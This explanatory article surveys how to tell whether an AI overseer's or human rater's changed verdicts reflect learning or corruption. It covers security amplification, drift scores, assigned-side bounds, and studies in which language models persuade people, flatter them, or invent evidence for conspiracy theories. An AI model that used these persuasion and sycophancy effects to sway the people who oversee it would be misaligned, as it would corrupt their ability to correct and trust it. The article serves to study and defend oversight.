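# Telling Corruption from Learning When an Overseer's Verdicts Change After Exposure to AI

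## Overseers, exposure and the two explanations of a changed verdict

In AI safety, an overseer is a person, a team or an AI system whose judgments developers use to train, approve or stop other AI systems. The overseer examines an answer, a plan or a piece of code and records a verdict, which may be an approval or rejection, a rating, or a probability, such as the probability that the code contains a flaw. When the same overseer judges the same cases again after months of work alongside AI, some verdicts change. The AI may have taught the overseer something, or it may have weakened or distorted the overseer's judgment. The old and new verdicts can look the same either way, which makes it hard to tell which has happened.

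Verdicts matter because developers act on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of shaping a language model's behaviour, people compare or rate the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model toward their preferences. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the method depends on accurate human judgement, and the feedback may become unreliable once models begin to surpass the people giving it. Other verdicts take effect immediately, as when an overseer rejects an agent's plan before the agent carries it out.

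A bad verdict can also make the next one worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the possibility of a loop that starts when a tired overseer approves a plan because its rationale reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give the next overseer less reason to look closely.

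### Why exposure comes with the job

Exposure means contact with AI arguments, explanations or outputs between two rounds of judging. Some of it comes from the judging itself, since the overseer is judging AI outputs. The rest comes from AI assistance. Overseers need help to judge work that they could not do themselves or could not check in the time available, and AI is the obvious source. Researchers call this use of AI scalable or amplified oversight. In one version, an AI critic points out flaws in an output. In another, called debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. In both, the overseer reads text that an AI wrote to influence their verdict.

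*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking the factual claims in AI outputs. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own explanation, confidence and label, but their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would leave little point in having the rater.

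*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports how AI assistance affected human accuracy on 122 low-confidence items, the kind that a system combining AI and human ratings would send to people. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. One form of assistance, called Top-2, raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, the latter gain being too small to distinguish from zero. On these items, direct exposure to model outputs led participants to adopt wrong AI answers more often than not.

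Showing an overseer evidence without the AI's opinion lets them get help with less exposure. But somebody or something still picks and arranges the evidence, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a person interprets it. An exchange can lead the overseer to the right verdict on the question at hand and still leave them with an interpretation that affects their later judgments.

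### Where the worry comes from

In December 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, published two short posts on the forum LessWrong, which are listed first on its *Human-AI Safety* page. Dai noted that machine-learning systems behave well on inputs like those they learned from but often badly on others, and that an adversary can search for inputs that make them fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. In a later comment, Dai restated the conclusion that designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to show that AI systems stay safe when they join a team of humans.

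The more surprising half of the argument was that aligned AI, meaning AI that is trying to do what its users want, might cause harm that nobody intends. Such a system might give people power faster than their moral thinking could adjust. While trying to find out what people most want, it might in effect search for the inputs on which their values misfire. If someone sincerely asked it for help with a moral question, it might give them a mistaken argument that is almost impossible to resist.

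Dai treated deliberate attacks as a separate problem. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has taken on the desired view, but a defender has no comparable test because it is unclear how to separate manipulation from useful information.

One commenter disputed the parallel between people and machine-learning systems, arguing that humans can reason explicitly and so ought to notice when they are facing the equivalent of an adversarial input. Dai answered that explicit reasoning also goes wrong, often for long periods, and that some arguments probably work on it the way adversarial images work on a classifier. Neither offered data. Dai has since asked for research into how serious the problem is. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), Dai's list of neglected AI risks, still includes the manipulation of humans by AI, "intentional and unintentional".

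The same worry had already come up in a concrete proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to build a strong overseer out of many weaker ones, a procedure called amplification. An overseer splits a hard question into parts, gives them to assistants who may be copies of the overseer, and combines their answers. Developers then train a model to imitate the whole group, and that model supplies the assistants for the next round.

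Such a group can usually tolerate random lapses, because if one copy goes wrong on one day in a million, the others can outvote it. A persuasive argument is a greater threat because the copies share their weaknesses. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a clever argument that convinces a copy of Christiano to sabotage the work. If ten copies saw the argument, all ten would become saboteurs. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, added that the first copy convinced could pass the argument on to the rest.

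Christiano proposed protecting the overseers by showing each one only small, simple pieces of the input. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on a single overseer, and k_0 the complexity of questions too simple to split further. Christiano defined the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a certain random process for generating questions produces Q, so rarer questions count as more complex. He expected someone to find a better definition. The hope is that k_A is greater than k_0. If it is, the group can break any input complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one, so no single overseer sees the whole attack. The group is then harder to corrupt than its members, and a group made of such groups is harder still.

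People could test by brute force whether simple questions are safe. Christiano estimated that ten people, each writing a question every 30 seconds, would produce about two million in a working year. He felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contained no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Saunders calculated that those figures would let an overseer read between 10 and 38 words of ordinary English at a time.

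Showing the overseer only small pieces of a task severely limits what it can do. Nobody translates a sentence well without seeing the whole sentence, and Christiano conceded that his shielded overseer would be "impoverished" and might have to look words up in a dictionary. Dai added that people's sense of what it means to be helpful, or to leave someone else in control, may be as hard to break into small pieces as their knowledge of a language. The overseer needs large pieces to learn these things, but the same pieces may corrupt it, so shielding blocks learning along with corruption.

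The two returned to the problem in a later exchange about AI filters that would screen messages before a person read them. Christiano thought a filter as capable as the attacker could predict a message's effect equally well. Dai asked how it would distinguish a long campaign to convert someone from an ordinary conversation about ethics. Christiano granted that a filter might recognise which of two messages pushes harder toward a conclusion, yet be unable to determine whether sound deliberation would have reached that conclusion anyway. He thought this could arise only where the right answer depends on things that other people know but the person and their AI do not.

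### Learning, corruption and manipulation

Drift is any systematic change in verdicts on the same cases over time, whatever the cause. Genuine learning is a change that comes from better evidence, better reasoning or greater skill. Corruption is a change that exposure causes through a process that does not improve judgment. The definitions of learning and corruption depend on how the verdict changed, so a verdict can become correct without any learning. An overseer who stops thinking and copies an AI that happens to be right will give more accurate verdicts without becoming a better judge. People disagree about which processes improve judgment, and any answer relies on a normative standard, a view of which verdicts or ways of reaching them are good.

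*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a change that looks like learning. The experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to start with a correct general belief and half with a mistaken one, and they made sure that prior knowledge of the answers could not explain any gain in accuracy after the debate. The human judges corrected themselves, but weaker AI models in the same role did not. The experimenters could call this correction because they knew the right answers, which developers who rely on an overseer often don't know.

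Manipulation is influence that deceives, pressures or bypasses a person's reasoning. It can cause corruption, but corruption can also happen without it. The tired overseer who approves a fluent plan has not been manipulated. The participants who adopted a model's wrong answers were not manipulated either, since a model can be wrong without any intent to mislead. Finding no lies or threats in an AI's arguments therefore does not show that the overseer's changed verdicts are free of corruption.

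Exposure can act on an AI overseer through the text in front of it, through stored notes that it rereads, or through further training on material that includes AI arguments. Comparing verdicts before and after exposure is easier with an AI overseer, because developers can keep a snapshot, a saved copy of the system, then restore it a year later and have it judge the same cases. A human overseer leaves only a weaker kind of snapshot, the record of earlier verdicts. To see how the person would have judged without the AI, researchers have to find an unexposed overseer, a comparable person who has not had the same exposure. A restored copy removes the doubt about whether the two overseers were alike to begin with, but it does not show which of them judges better.

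### Four patterns and an invented example

Two kinds of case make comparisons over time possible. A frozen case is one that nobody alters between the first judging and the second, so a new verdict cannot come from a new question. A checkable case is one whose right answer someone can establish independently of the overseer. With such cases in hand, the patterns that people most often propose as signs of corruption are these:

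1. The verdicts drift toward the positions that AI systems argued for.
2. The changes are concentrated on the cases that the overseer discussed with an AI.
3. Accuracy on checkable cases falls.
4. Independent reflection, by someone who thinks the case through without the AI, does not reproduce the change.

The figures for the first three come from an invented example. A panel judges 400 frozen cases, approving or rejecting each, and judges them all again a year later. In between, it discusses 200 of the cases with an AI that always argues for approval. Half of those 200 are checkable, as are half of the 200 it does not discuss with the AI.

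| | Discussed with the AI | Not discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 200 |
| Approvals, first round | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| Changes from reject to approve | 48 | 20 |
| Changes from approve to reject | 12 | 12 |
| Approvals, second round | 116 (58%) | 88 (44%) |
| Checkable cases | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy on checkable cases, first round | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on checkable cases, second round | 74% | 81% |

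The panel changed its verdict on 60 of the cases it had discussed with the AI and on 32 of those it had not.

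## Verdicts that move toward what AI systems argued

In the invented example the AI argued for approval every time, so each change from reject to approve moved the panel toward the AI and each change from approve to reject moved it away. A real assistant argues for approval on some cases and for rejection on others. Somebody has to log which side it took on each case, because without that log nobody can later work out which way a verdict moved. With it, the directional drift score is

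(changes toward the AI's side − changes away from it) ÷ all changes

The score is 1 if every change moved toward the AI's side, −1 if every change moved away from it, and 0 if the changes split evenly. For the cases the panel discussed, the score is (48 − 12)/60 = 0.6. The AI took no side on the other 200 cases, so the nearest equivalent is movement toward approval, which gives (20 − 12)/32 = 0.25. For ratings or probabilities, researchers can add up the distance moved toward the AI's side, subtract the distance moved away from it, and divide by the total distance moved.

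The score does not reflect how many verdicts changed. An overseer who changed three verdicts in a thousand, all toward the AI, would score 1. Readers also need the number of changes, partly to judge whether luck could explain the score. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a score from 60 changes would typically fall within about 0.13 of zero, and a score from 32 changes within about 0.18. Luck could easily produce the panel's score of 0.25 but would almost never produce its score of 0.6.

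The baseline for this panel should be somewhat above zero, though, because in the first round it rejected 120 of the discussed cases and approved 80, so more verdicts could move toward approval than away from it. An overseer who reversed 15% of those verdicts at random would, on average, make 18 changes toward the AI's position and 12 away from it, scoring 0.2 without any influence from the AI. Calculating a separate reversal rate for each kind of verdict avoids this problem. The panel reversed 40% of the rejections that the AI argued against (48 of 120) and 15% of the approvals that the AI supported (12 of 80).

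An experiment's design can push the score to 1. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had two OpenAI models judge which of two answers was better, for 100 pairs of answers, and then challenged the verdicts. The models changed 2 of 200 verdicts when asked the same question again without a challenge. When the challenge always favoured the answer that the model had just rejected, 49% of the verdicts flipped, and every flip was necessarily toward the challenger.

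The researchers then chose the favoured answer independently of the first verdict. This time 19.4% of verdicts flipped, but the models ended up on the favoured side 49.4% of the time, against 51.3% after a neutral request to reconsider, so the challenges changed verdicts without moving them toward the favoured answer. Appeals to the authority of outside experts were the most disruptive, and they lowered the models' agreement with human preferences from 63.7% to 60.5%. An overseer's judgments can therefore get worse when challenged, even if its drift score stays near zero.

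### Moving people in a chosen direction

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest test of whether conversation with AI moves opinion. Its three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue a particular position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the model's effect as the gap between these participants' final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

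The strongest models, all from 2024 and 2025, moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points. The highest and lowest figures both came from versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently after the initial phase. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.9 points more. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

The number of checkable factual claims a model made mattered most for persuasion. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The link also held when the researchers measured information by how much participants felt they had learned. Someone persuaded by an argument full of factual claims may therefore sincerely report having learned a lot.

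The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across all the conditions tested.

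False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. Across the experiments, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People responded to the quantity of information, and its accuracy made little difference. This makes it hard to judge the quality of an argument from the direction in which verdicts drift.

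A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A panel that judges its frozen cases again the day after a discussion will therefore show more drift than one that waits a month. People also forget things they have properly learned, so fading does not show whether the change was corruption or learning.

These models were trying to persuade, which an overseer's assistant usually isn't instructed to do. Writing assistants are closer to ordinary office use. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on a debatable question. Some saw autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had slanted to one side.

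In the first experiment, on standardized testing in schools, people who saw the AI's writing suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. The shift was larger than among people who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and it appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded everyone's views weeks in advance. Those who saw the suggestions moved toward the AI's side, while the control group did not move.

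Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference. In classification tasks, however, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a general warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's systematic mistakes when they later decided alone. Warnings may work better when a question has a definite answer to check against, but neither set of experiments tested that.

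*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how the influence may work. Writers who use inline suggestions stop drawing ideas from memory and instead evaluate and elaborate on what the AI offers. An overseer who lets an assistant complete the written reasons for a verdict is in much the same position, and may never realize they are responding to an argument.

### Overseers that are language models

Language models' stated positions also change. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions about their positions before and after a task that filled their context with text. In some tasks, another model argued with the first for ten rounds, either in a two-sided debate or by one-sided persuasion, and the questions concerned moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In other tasks, the model read long political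 texts or did its own web research, and the questions concerned political issues. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed for the four models that did all four tasks.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

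The debate and persuasion figures have the same weakness as a challenge that always opposes the first verdict, because the researchers used questions on which the two models disagreed. A model that changed its answer could only move toward its opponent. The reading task is better evidence of direction. Nobody argued with the model, yet its stated positions moved toward the politics of what it had read. Grok 4 shifted most, on 27.2% of answers. Conservative texts moved the models further than progressive ones did. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the models' progressive starting positions, which left more room to move the other way.

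They also tried to find out which part of the text caused the shifts. Blanking out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, up to 200 of them, did not consistently shrink the shifts, and giving the model only those sentences did not reproduce the full effect. If the model had been weighing evidence on the question, the relevant sentences would probably have mattered more, so this looks more like a response to the general tone of the material than like learning. The test is rough, however, because the researchers picked out relevant sentences by similarity of meaning, and a passage can bear on gun control without resembling a sentence about it.

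Most of the change in GPT-5's and Claude 4 Sonnet's stated beliefs happened early in a conversation, but their choices in practical tasks kept changing as the conversation got longer. Someone who checks an AI overseer by asking its opinions could conclude that it has stopped changing while its decisions are still shifting.

An AI overseer also changes some verdicts for reasons unrelated to AI arguments. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions to a model that was classifying conversations changed 24 of 299 verdicts, with no dominant direction. Making a model firmer can also make it worse at updating when it should. In tests of how models handle changing beliefs over many sessions, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) found in *BeliefShift* that models that adapted strongly to the user resisted drift poorly, while models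 that stuck closely to facts missed legitimate changes of belief.

### Why a pull toward the AI may be learning

The evidence so far shows that AI arguments influence overseers' verdicts. Whether that influence is corruption depends on whether the AI was right, and an overseer who learns well will also move toward the views of an AI that is usually right.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, could detect both kinds of pull because they knew the right answers. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked with three simple algorithms, one always correct, one that overestimated by 25 points on average, and one that was noisy. On each trial they gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it.

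With the biased algorithm, the rightward bias in participants' own estimates grew from 0.6 points to 2.7. With the correct algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. On a common scale, the two effects were the same size, though participants believed that the correct algorithm had influenced them more. An observer could not have identified the biased algorithm from the strength of its influence or from the participants' own account of it. Glickman and Sharot add that it can be perfectly rational for people to learn an AI's bias if they have reason to think the AI is better than they are.

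The drift score of an ideal learner, who changes a verdict only to correct a mistake, depends on the AI's accuracy. A correction moves the learner toward the AI if the AI argued for the right answer, and away from it if the AI argued for the learner's mistaken verdict. If r is the share of corrected cases on which the AI argued for the right answer, the learner's drift score is r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1. When r is 0.8, the score is 0.6, the same as the panel's.

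The panel in the example was not an ideal learner, because its accuracy on checkable cases fell. On cases that nobody can check, the 0.6 has to be interpreted without that evidence. Suppose, as another invented figure, that 90% of a corrupted overseer's changes go toward the AI whether or not the AI is right. If the changes are independent, 48 toward the AI and 12 away favour corruption over ideal learning by about 7,300 to 1 when r is 0.5, but favour learning by about 14 to 1 when r is 0.8. Two people who disagree about how good the AI is can therefore reason correctly from the same record and reach opposite conclusions.

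Checking the AI's facts does not settle the value of r. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but a true claim can support a mistaken conclusion, and many of the political questions had no agreed right answer. Expert opinion can sometimes serve as the standard instead. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to persuade people who held an economic misconception to adopt the consensus view of academic economists, without fabricating evidence. Most economists would call a move toward the AI's view an improvement, but someone who distrusts the consensus would not.

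Treating every departure from an overseer's earlier views as harm, even as a precaution, would count learning as harm too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. Assigning the AI's side at random makes it easier to show that the AI caused a change, and subtracting ordinary drift makes it easier to measure how large the change was, but neither step supplies the missing r.

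### When the AI agrees with the overseer

The drift score fails in a different way if the AI tells overseers what they already think. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning. Suppose an assistant learns that a reviewer is inclined to approve a certain kind of code change, and argues for approval each time. The reviewer already agrees, so verdicts can only move away from what the AI argued. Even one such change gives a score of −1, which would make the reviewer look resistant to the AI. If no verdict changes, there is no score.

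The flattery can still have an effect without changing a verdict, by making someone who already felt in the right more sure of it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in which AI responses that affirmed one side of a personal conflict changed what people believed about the conflict and what they intended to do about it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites work by Steve Rathje and colleagues reporting that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases their overconfidence. Neither effect would appear in an approve-or-reject record.

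If reviewers record probabilities, a rise from 60% to 90% in one reviewer's estimate that some code is safe is visible after an agreeable conversation, even if the verdict stays the same. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) applies a version of this to groups, comparing the average choices of people who initially leaned one way with those of people who leaned the other. If the AI pushes everyone further in the direction they already leaned, the gap between the two groups widens, even if few people switch sides.

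Probabilities do not capture the corrections that an overseer would have made but didn't. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and could then revise their answer. They revised 32.7% of answers when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed, while people who worked without a partner revised about 4%. A record of changed verdicts would miss the revisions that the AI's agreement prevented. Even a careful comparison with people working alone would not show whether the drop in revisions was corruption or learning, since an AI that agrees with a correct verdict gives the overseer a good reason to stop doubting it.

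## Whether the verdict follows whichever side the AI is assigned

Experimenters cannot use the drift score to tell learning from corruption unless they know how often the AI argued for the right answer. They can set that rate by choosing the AI's side with a coin flip. The AI then argues for the right answer about half the time, even on cases that nobody can check, so an overseer who always sides with it will be wrong about half the time.

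The test uses a fixed case with one right answer, which nobody needs to know. A coin flip decides whether the AI argues for approval or rejection, and it argues that side as persuasively as it can. The overseer reads the arguments and records a verdict. A person who has already judged a case can't judge it again without being influenced by the first time, so experimenters either give the case to many comparable people or give one person many cases, flipping the coin for each person or case. With an AI overseer, they can restore the same snapshot twice and show each copy a different side. Let p1 be the approval rate when the AI argues for approval, and p0 the rate when it argues for rejection.

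Suppose that approval is right. The error rate is then 1 − p1 when the AI argues for approval and 1 − p0 when it argues against, and the average of the two is

1 − (p1 + p0)/2

If rejection is right, every approval is an error, and the average is

(p1 + p0)/2

Neither average can be smaller than (p1 − p0)/2. The first exceeds it by 1 − p1, which is never negative, and the second exceeds it by p0, which is never negative either. So whichever answer is right,

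average error ≥ (p1 − p0)/2

If p1 is 0.7 and p0 is 0.4, the overseer is wrong at least 15% of the time, and the experimenters know this without looking up any answers.

For a single case, the average error rate is 45% if approval is right and 55% if rejection is right, both well above 15%. The 15% figure is useful when experimenters pool many cases with different right answers. For example, an overseer might correctly approve 40% of the cases whatever the AI argues, correctly reject another 30%, and go along with the AI on the remaining 30%. This overseer would produce these approval rates and be wrong exactly 15% of the time.

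The bound counts only mistakes that depend on which side the AI is assigned. An overseer who approves everything has p1 and p0 both equal to 1, so the bound is zero no matter how many cases the overseer should have rejected. The bound cannot be calculated for the panel in the invented example, because that panel has no p0.

Quiz questions with known answers let us compare the bound with the actual error rate. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer ten two-option questions while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right or the wrong option, chosen at random each time. People were right 82.4% of the time when the AI argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The gap of 27.3 points implies an error rate of at least 13.7%. The actual rate was higher, at 31.3%, because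 people also made mistakes unrelated to the AI.

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for those who talked to the AI, averaged over the two sides. The arguments changed many answers without improving accuracy overall. A judge who made good use of the arguments would have done at least as well as people working alone, so a group without the AI is worth adding to any test of this kind.

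### Finding errors without an answer key

The reasoning behind the bound is also used in a wider family of tests. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for mistakes in systems whose individual decisions no human can grade by searching for decisions that cannot all be right. Suppose that whenever inputs satisfy a relation P, the right answers must satisfy a relation Q. If a system's outputs for such inputs break Q, at least one of them must be wrong, though nobody can tell which. In the assigned-side test, P is that two overseers are judging the same case, and Q is that their verdicts match.

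Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a chessboard with no pawns and no castling cannot change who is winning. Yet the program's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, for 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model refused bail but granted it once the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Some of their other checks use the rules of probability, which also underlie the tests of whether belief changes are coherent.

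Passing such a check does not establish that a system is right, and a more thorough search can find more failures. When Fluri and colleagues used a search algorithm to evolve chess positions that would expose the program's errors, they found up to nine times as many serious inconsistencies as with random sampling. Similarly, a test that uses an ordinary assistant as its advocate will probably understate what a system built to persuade could do.

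The chess analogy is imperfect because a rotated board contains the same information as the original, whereas two overseers who heard opposite sides have seen different evidence. A sensible juror who hears only the prosecution will convict more often than one who hears only the defence. So although the gap between p1 and p0 sets a lower bound on the errors, it doesn't by itself show that the overseer reasoned badly.

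### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, assigned an AI's side at random in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. The AI then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes. Afterward, the participant rated the theory again. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

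| Study | AI model | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | GPT-4o, told to use only truthful arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

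In Study 1, with 1,092 participants, the two shifts were too close in size to tell apart. The error bound also applies to these ratings if we treat them as probabilities and measure error as distance from the truth, with 100 for a true theory and 0 for a false one. The two groups moved 25.7 points apart, so their ratings must have been off by at least about 13 points on average. The actual error was much larger, since an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, while average belief started at 55 and ended near 69 in one group and 43 in the other.

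The averages hide the fact that large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it. Belief moved 40 points or more in the AI's direction for 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, but for only 7% of those who heard arguments in its favour. Arguing for a theory tended to persuade many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it persuaded fewer people to drop it altogether. Belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also rose or fell along with belief in the one discussed.

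Participants' opinions of the AI gave them little protection from being misled. In Study 1, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI had argued for the theory, and by 0.37 after it had argued against it. People rated the arguments of the misleading AI, which argued for the theory, as stronger and said it gave them more new information, and they thought the two AIs were about equally unbiased. One reason may be that participants had picked theories they half believed, so an AI arguing against the theory was contradicting them. But when Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four studies in which the AI had argued its assigned side, trust and ratings were slightly higher for the AI that argued against the theory.

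In Study 3, requiring the AI to argue truthfully cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it roughly unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the AI failing to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. But even when the AI did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of what the same model had achieved without the rule.

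Accurate statements could still mislead. Costello and colleagues found that, in their first three studies, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the quarter of pro-theory conversations with the most accurate claims. An AI can mislead this way by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would correct the impression they give.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in Study 4, tried to promote the theories in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and belief in that group fell by 14.0 points. Such refusals complicate the test because the overseer no longer hears the side the experimenters assigned. Models refuse more often when the assigned side is false, so dropping those conversations would leave the two groups with different mixes of cases, and the pooled bound would no longer hold. It is safer to count every conversation under its randomly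 assigned side, even though the gap will be smaller.

Study 4 also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and rate how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in the theory's favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, that share rose by under 9 points with Claude and Grok, increases that could be due to chance, and hardly at all with Gemini. People seem to be more careful about what they publicly endorse than about what they privately believe. If official verdicts work the same way, a test that records only approvals and rejections may find a smaller gap than one that also records private probability estimates.

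### What correction undoes

After the second rating, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI might have used false information. Costello and colleagues then had a fresh copy of GPT-4o go through the earlier conversation and rebut its false claims. In Study 1, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it dropped by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below.

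In Study 4, participants who had heard arguments against their theory also went through a corrective conversation, and the earlier effect persisted. This is evidence against the idea that ratings fell below their starting point only because people follow whichever AI spoke last. An overseer still could not rely fully on the reversal, for two reasons. The final rating came straight after the correction, so it does not show how long the correction lasts. The correcting AI also had the whole transcript and the first AI's instructions, so it knew which way the participant had been pushed. Outside an experiment, those instructions may not be available.

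### When people resist the wrong side

Conspiracy theories concern matters that few participants could check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability. Students averaged 49% on these questions without help. Each participant discussed five of them with an AI. On the fifth, the AI always took the side the participant had rejected.

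In one experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Among participants who had been told the right answer after each conversation, 21% switched to the wrong answer if the AI had been wrong on all four earlier questions, and 67% did so if it had been right on all four. Participants who had received no feedback did not learn to tell the two AIs apart. Of these, 48% switched if the AI had always been wrong and 38% if it had always been right, a difference that chance could explain. Experimenters who reveal the answer after each question will therefore teach overseers to discount a bad adviser, and may underestimate how much verdicts follow the AI's assigned side in ordinary work, where answers often arrive late or not at all.

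Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the AI's earlier record could not have revealed which side it was on. The AI won people over 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were already confident, with a gap of about 17 points among those who had been 90% sure of their answer and about 1 point among those who had been 50% sure. People who know something about a question can resist a bad argument, but those who don't are about as easily persuaded of a falsehood as of the truth. An overseer who needs the AI's help is likely to be in the second group.

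Liu and colleagues found more resistance. Over the ten questions, people's willingness to go along with Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer and showed no clear change when it argued for the right one. Participants could answer 70% of the questions unaided, which may have given them more chances to notice when Claude was wrong.

In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned sides to both GPT-5 and human advisers and compared how often each persuaded people. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Arguing for the truth helped human advisers more than it helped GPT-5, but chance could account for that difference, so the comparison is suggestive at most. If the difference is real, the habits that protect people from a bluffing colleague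 work less well against a fluent model.

### One adviser or two

Research on debate has used assigned sides for years, usually in a baseline called consultancy. A single adviser argues for an answer chosen by coin flip, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set-up with questions about short stories that the advisers had read and the judges had not. With human advisers, judges were right 74% of the time after a consultancy and 84% after a debate. Advisers who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and there was no opponent to bring it up.

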